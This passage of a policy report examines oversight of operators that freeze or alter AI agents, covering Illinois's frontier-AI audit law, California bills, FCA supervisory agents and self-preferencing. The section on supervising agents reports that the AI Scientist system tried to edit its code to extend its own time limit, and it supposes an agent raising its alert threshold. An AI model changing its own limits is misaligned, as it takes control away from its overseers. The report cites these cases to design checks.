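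Successful appeals can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. If the first platform in the table wrongly froze the 2,000 agents whose owners won on appeal, at least 2 percent of its freezes were mistaken. To estimate the full rate, an auditor must draw a random sample from all interventions, including those nobody contested. With 1,000 cases and a true error rate of 5 percent, the estimate would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. This works only if the operator logged every intervention.

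### When the operator ignores the result

A court can compel an operator that ignores a recommendation, for example with a daily penalty like the one in Mekić's case against X. It can also demand evidence that an owner could not obtain, such as X's unredacted moderation notes.

Courts are slow, though, and often consider only whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Elliott's claim over the cancelled nickel trades took more than two and a half years, and winning could not have restored the market of March 2022.

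The threat of damages restrains an overseer only if the overseer has to pay them. The London Metal Exchange has statutory immunity for most of its regulatory work, and Aave Labs offered to cover the Arbitrum council's liabilities without a cap. Damages equal to the owner's loss may also be too small to deter hidden misconduct. Suppose an operator earns $10,000 by secretly slowing a rival's agent, with a 5 percent chance of getting caught. The penalty must exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $200,000 before the scheme loses money on average.

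The power to intervene is easiest to take away when it expires by default. ESMA's restrictions on short selling lapse after three months unless it renews them, so ending them doesn't require proof of misconduct. Arbitrum's token holders can decline to re-elect a council member. Customers of a private platform can't vote out its managers, and although they can leave, an agent may be worth much less elsewhere if it can't take its ratings and contracts along. A court or regulator that finds serious misuse could order the operator to let outside reviewers decide when to freeze agents, rather than abolish the power, which would also help thieves.

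### What the audits of 2026 cover

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier AI developers. Its Senate Bill 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies the requirement to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

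The developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, protecting its models and governing its own use of them. An auditor checks each year whether it has complied. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the Act bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and requires a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

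These audits examine safety, so they would cover a developer's interventions against customers only where its safety plan does. If Anthropic had included Fable 5's hidden safeguard in such a plan, an auditor might have checked that the safeguard worked, but would have had no clear duty to ask how often it weakened harmless answers. An audit of Meta also wouldn't cover Moltbook's bans and freezes just because Meta owns the forum.

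The auditor can't order the developer to change anything. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

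The Act's protection for employees may be more useful against hidden interventions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal channel for employees to report concerns. The developer must update employees who report every month and send its directors a summary every quarter. Employees can also use a hotline run by the attorney general. An employee who knows that a colleague secretly altered a customer's agent can report it even if the log has no record of the change, but the Act fully protects the employee only if the concern falls within its scope.

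Two California bills approach audits differently. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some injury claims. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, and would also give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

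Federal rules could eventually replace part of the Illinois system. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can designate federal audit rules as equivalent if they are at least as strict. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea, according to DLA Piper.

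The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

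Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. An evaluator inside the company could notice a problem months before an annual audit, but may become too friendly with the people they evaluate.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who pays | What is binding |
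|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with rules on model safety | The developer | The audit, from 2028; the auditor can't give orders |
| California SB 813, early 2025 text | Developers' safety practices | Probably the developer | Nothing, unless a developer seeks certification |
| California AB 1405, 2025 text | AI systems, under rules for auditors | Whoever commissions the audit | The auditor's duties |
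| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Probably the companies | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly model development and safety | Probably the developers | Nothing beyond a public promise |

None of these arrangements clearly requires an audit of what a company does to other people's agents. The accord comes closest because "internal controls" could include rules on who may freeze or alter those agents, but a company could read the phrase more narrowly.

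Who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms pay the dispute bodies but users choose among them, so a body that always sided with platforms would soon run out of cases, while one that always sided with users might attract more. In Illinois, the developer both chooses and pays the auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. An agent platform could avoid both problems by paying into a common fund and letting a regulator or an owners' association assign the auditor.

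The auditor should also decide which events to examine, a choice that OpenAI made itself after the Hugging Face break-in.

### When the overseer is an AI agent

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to use AI agents to help supervise financial companies. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, recommended an "Agentic Supervisory Model" to find risks that no single company can see. The model might let the regulator's agents communicate directly with companies' agents. Mills wants the model to support human supervisors and calls for audit and escalation procedures.

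The FCA has begun with monitoring. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator is developing a "market first responder agent" to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions. The FCA is also building tools to oversee 60,000 firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Agentic AI* (2026) identifies these 60,000 as legal and accounting firms. The first responder would work with a billion rows of data a day, more than any human team could read.

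Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that the FCA intends to keep human decision-making at the core of regulatory action. An AI agent could still make important choices before a human gets involved. If it ranks 9,000 firms by suspicion and staff examine only the top 50, the agent has in effect decided to leave the other 8,950 alone. Humans should therefore set the thresholds and regularly examine a random sample of firms the agent didn't flag.

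Mills describes five roles for people who work with AI, from operating it as a tool to observing while it acts within agreed limits. FCA staff could safely observe while an agent sorts data. Before the FCA restricts a firm's business, a person should have weighed the evidence and considered milder options. This is closer to Mills's consultant role, in which AI compares the options and a human decides, than to the approver role, in which a human authorises an action that AI has prepared.

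The volume of alerts could weaken human review. If an agent checked all 9,000 firms every day and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would raise nine false alarms a day. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it does and can control it. Staff would therefore need the data behind each alert as well as the agent's summary.

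A supervising agent also shouldn't be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh recall that experiments run by the AI Scientist, a research system built by Sakana AI, exceeded their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervising agent under pressure to clear a backlog of alerts might similarly raise the alert threshold.

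A firm's options depend on what the FCA does with the agent's output. Suppose a firm reports a £10,000 trade as £1 million because it entered pence as pounds, and the agent flags the trade as possible manipulation. The alert alone doesn't change the firm's legal rights, so the firm has no decision to appeal. It can correct the figure and, if the FCA handles the matter badly, complain to the FCA and then to an independent commissioner, who can recommend a remedy but not impose one.

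If the FCA restricts the firm's business because of the alert, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the firm stronger rights. The FCA must send a written notice with reasons and let the firm respond. It can make the restriction immediate only if it reasonably considers this necessary. Someone who didn't gather the evidence must normally take part in the decision, and a supervisor who only forwards the agent's findings would be poorly suited to that role. The firm can then take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which can send the decision back to the FCA to reconsider.

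To use these rights, the firm has to know that the £1 million figure caused the alert. The FCA could disclose that record but withhold the exact threshold, which might help real manipulators avoid detection. It should also keep the version of the model and rules that produced the alert, because an updated agent might not flag the same trade.

Mills warns that shared reliance on similar models can cause failures across the financial system. If the FCA's agent ran on the same model as the firms' agents, it might miss the same mistakes.

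### When the operator runs competing agents

An operator that runs its own agents can profit from restricting other people's. Lowering a rival's place in search results may be enough, without freezing it outright. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping comparison service in search results while its algorithms demoted rivals. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Mills expects similar power in finance, where whoever controls a customer's AI assistant could influence which products the customer sees.

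Investigating a rival can be profitable too. To check a competitor's agent for fraud, the operator may read its messages, prices and customer list. It should keep that information from the staff who run its own agents. Amazon similarly promised the European Commission in 2022 that it would not use independent sellers' private data for its own retail business. An independent trustee monitors Amazon's compliance.

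To test whether an operator favours its own agents, an auditor could give two groups of reviewers the same 100 case files, with a rival named as the agents' owner in one set and the operator in the other. If the reviewers freeze 30 agents in the first set and 12 in the second, the agents' conduct can't explain the difference, and chance would rarely produce one that large. Comparing the operator's actual freeze rates wouldn't settle the question, because if it freezes 2 percent of rivals' agents and 0.5 percent of its own, the rivals may commit more fraud.

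Reviewers may guess they are being tested, but a ranking algorithm is easier to check because an auditor can run it on both versions of the test. The operator can also remove owners' names from real cases, or send every case involving a competitor to outside reviewers. In an emergency, the operator's own staff could still impose a short freeze while the outside reviewers read the file.

### Who checks the last checker?

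If an auditor checks the operator, somebody may need to check the auditor. AB 1405 would have a state agency register auditors, and a court might then have to review the agency. Every safeguard can seem to need another one above it.

Each extra layer of review usually catches fewer errors than the one before. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 wrongful freezes, and each review body corrects 80 percent of those that reach it. The first leaves 200 uncorrected, the second 40 and the third 8. A fourth would correct only about six more, which may not justify its cost.

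That calculation assumes every freeze is visible to someone. If 50 of the 1,000 freezes never enter the log and every oversight body relies on the log, at least 50 will go uncorrected however many bodies there are. A new source of evidence, such as owners' records or an employee's report, would then help more than a fourth body reading the same log.

Overseers can also check one another, so they don't need a final overseer whom everyone trusts. Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators certify dispute bodies and can withdraw the certificate. Platforms must publish how often they carry out the bodies' decisions, and some bodies, such as User Rights, publish their own figures. Eder and colleagues point out that a regulator can investigate if the two sets of figures differ. Courts can review the regulator's actions.

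Checks on overseers work only if information from one body reaches another that can act on it. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) compared the OpenClaw ecosystem with a list of 64 functions that a society of agents might need, and found evidence for at most 19 percent of them and no coordination between the institutions that did exist. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of human societies, so a low score doesn't prove that agents need all 64. But coordination clearly matters when an auditor finds a wrongful freeze and has no power to lift it.

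Bodies meant to check each other can end up protecting each other. An auditor may hope for more work from the operator, and a regulator's staff may hope for jobs there. Even honest bodies can deadlock, leaving an innocent owner's agent frozen while they argue over who decides. A platform can reduce these risks by funding each body from a different source, setting deadlines for decisions, and specifying what happens to the agent if a body misses its deadline. The operator must not be able to change those rules by itself, or it could replace any body that ruled against it.
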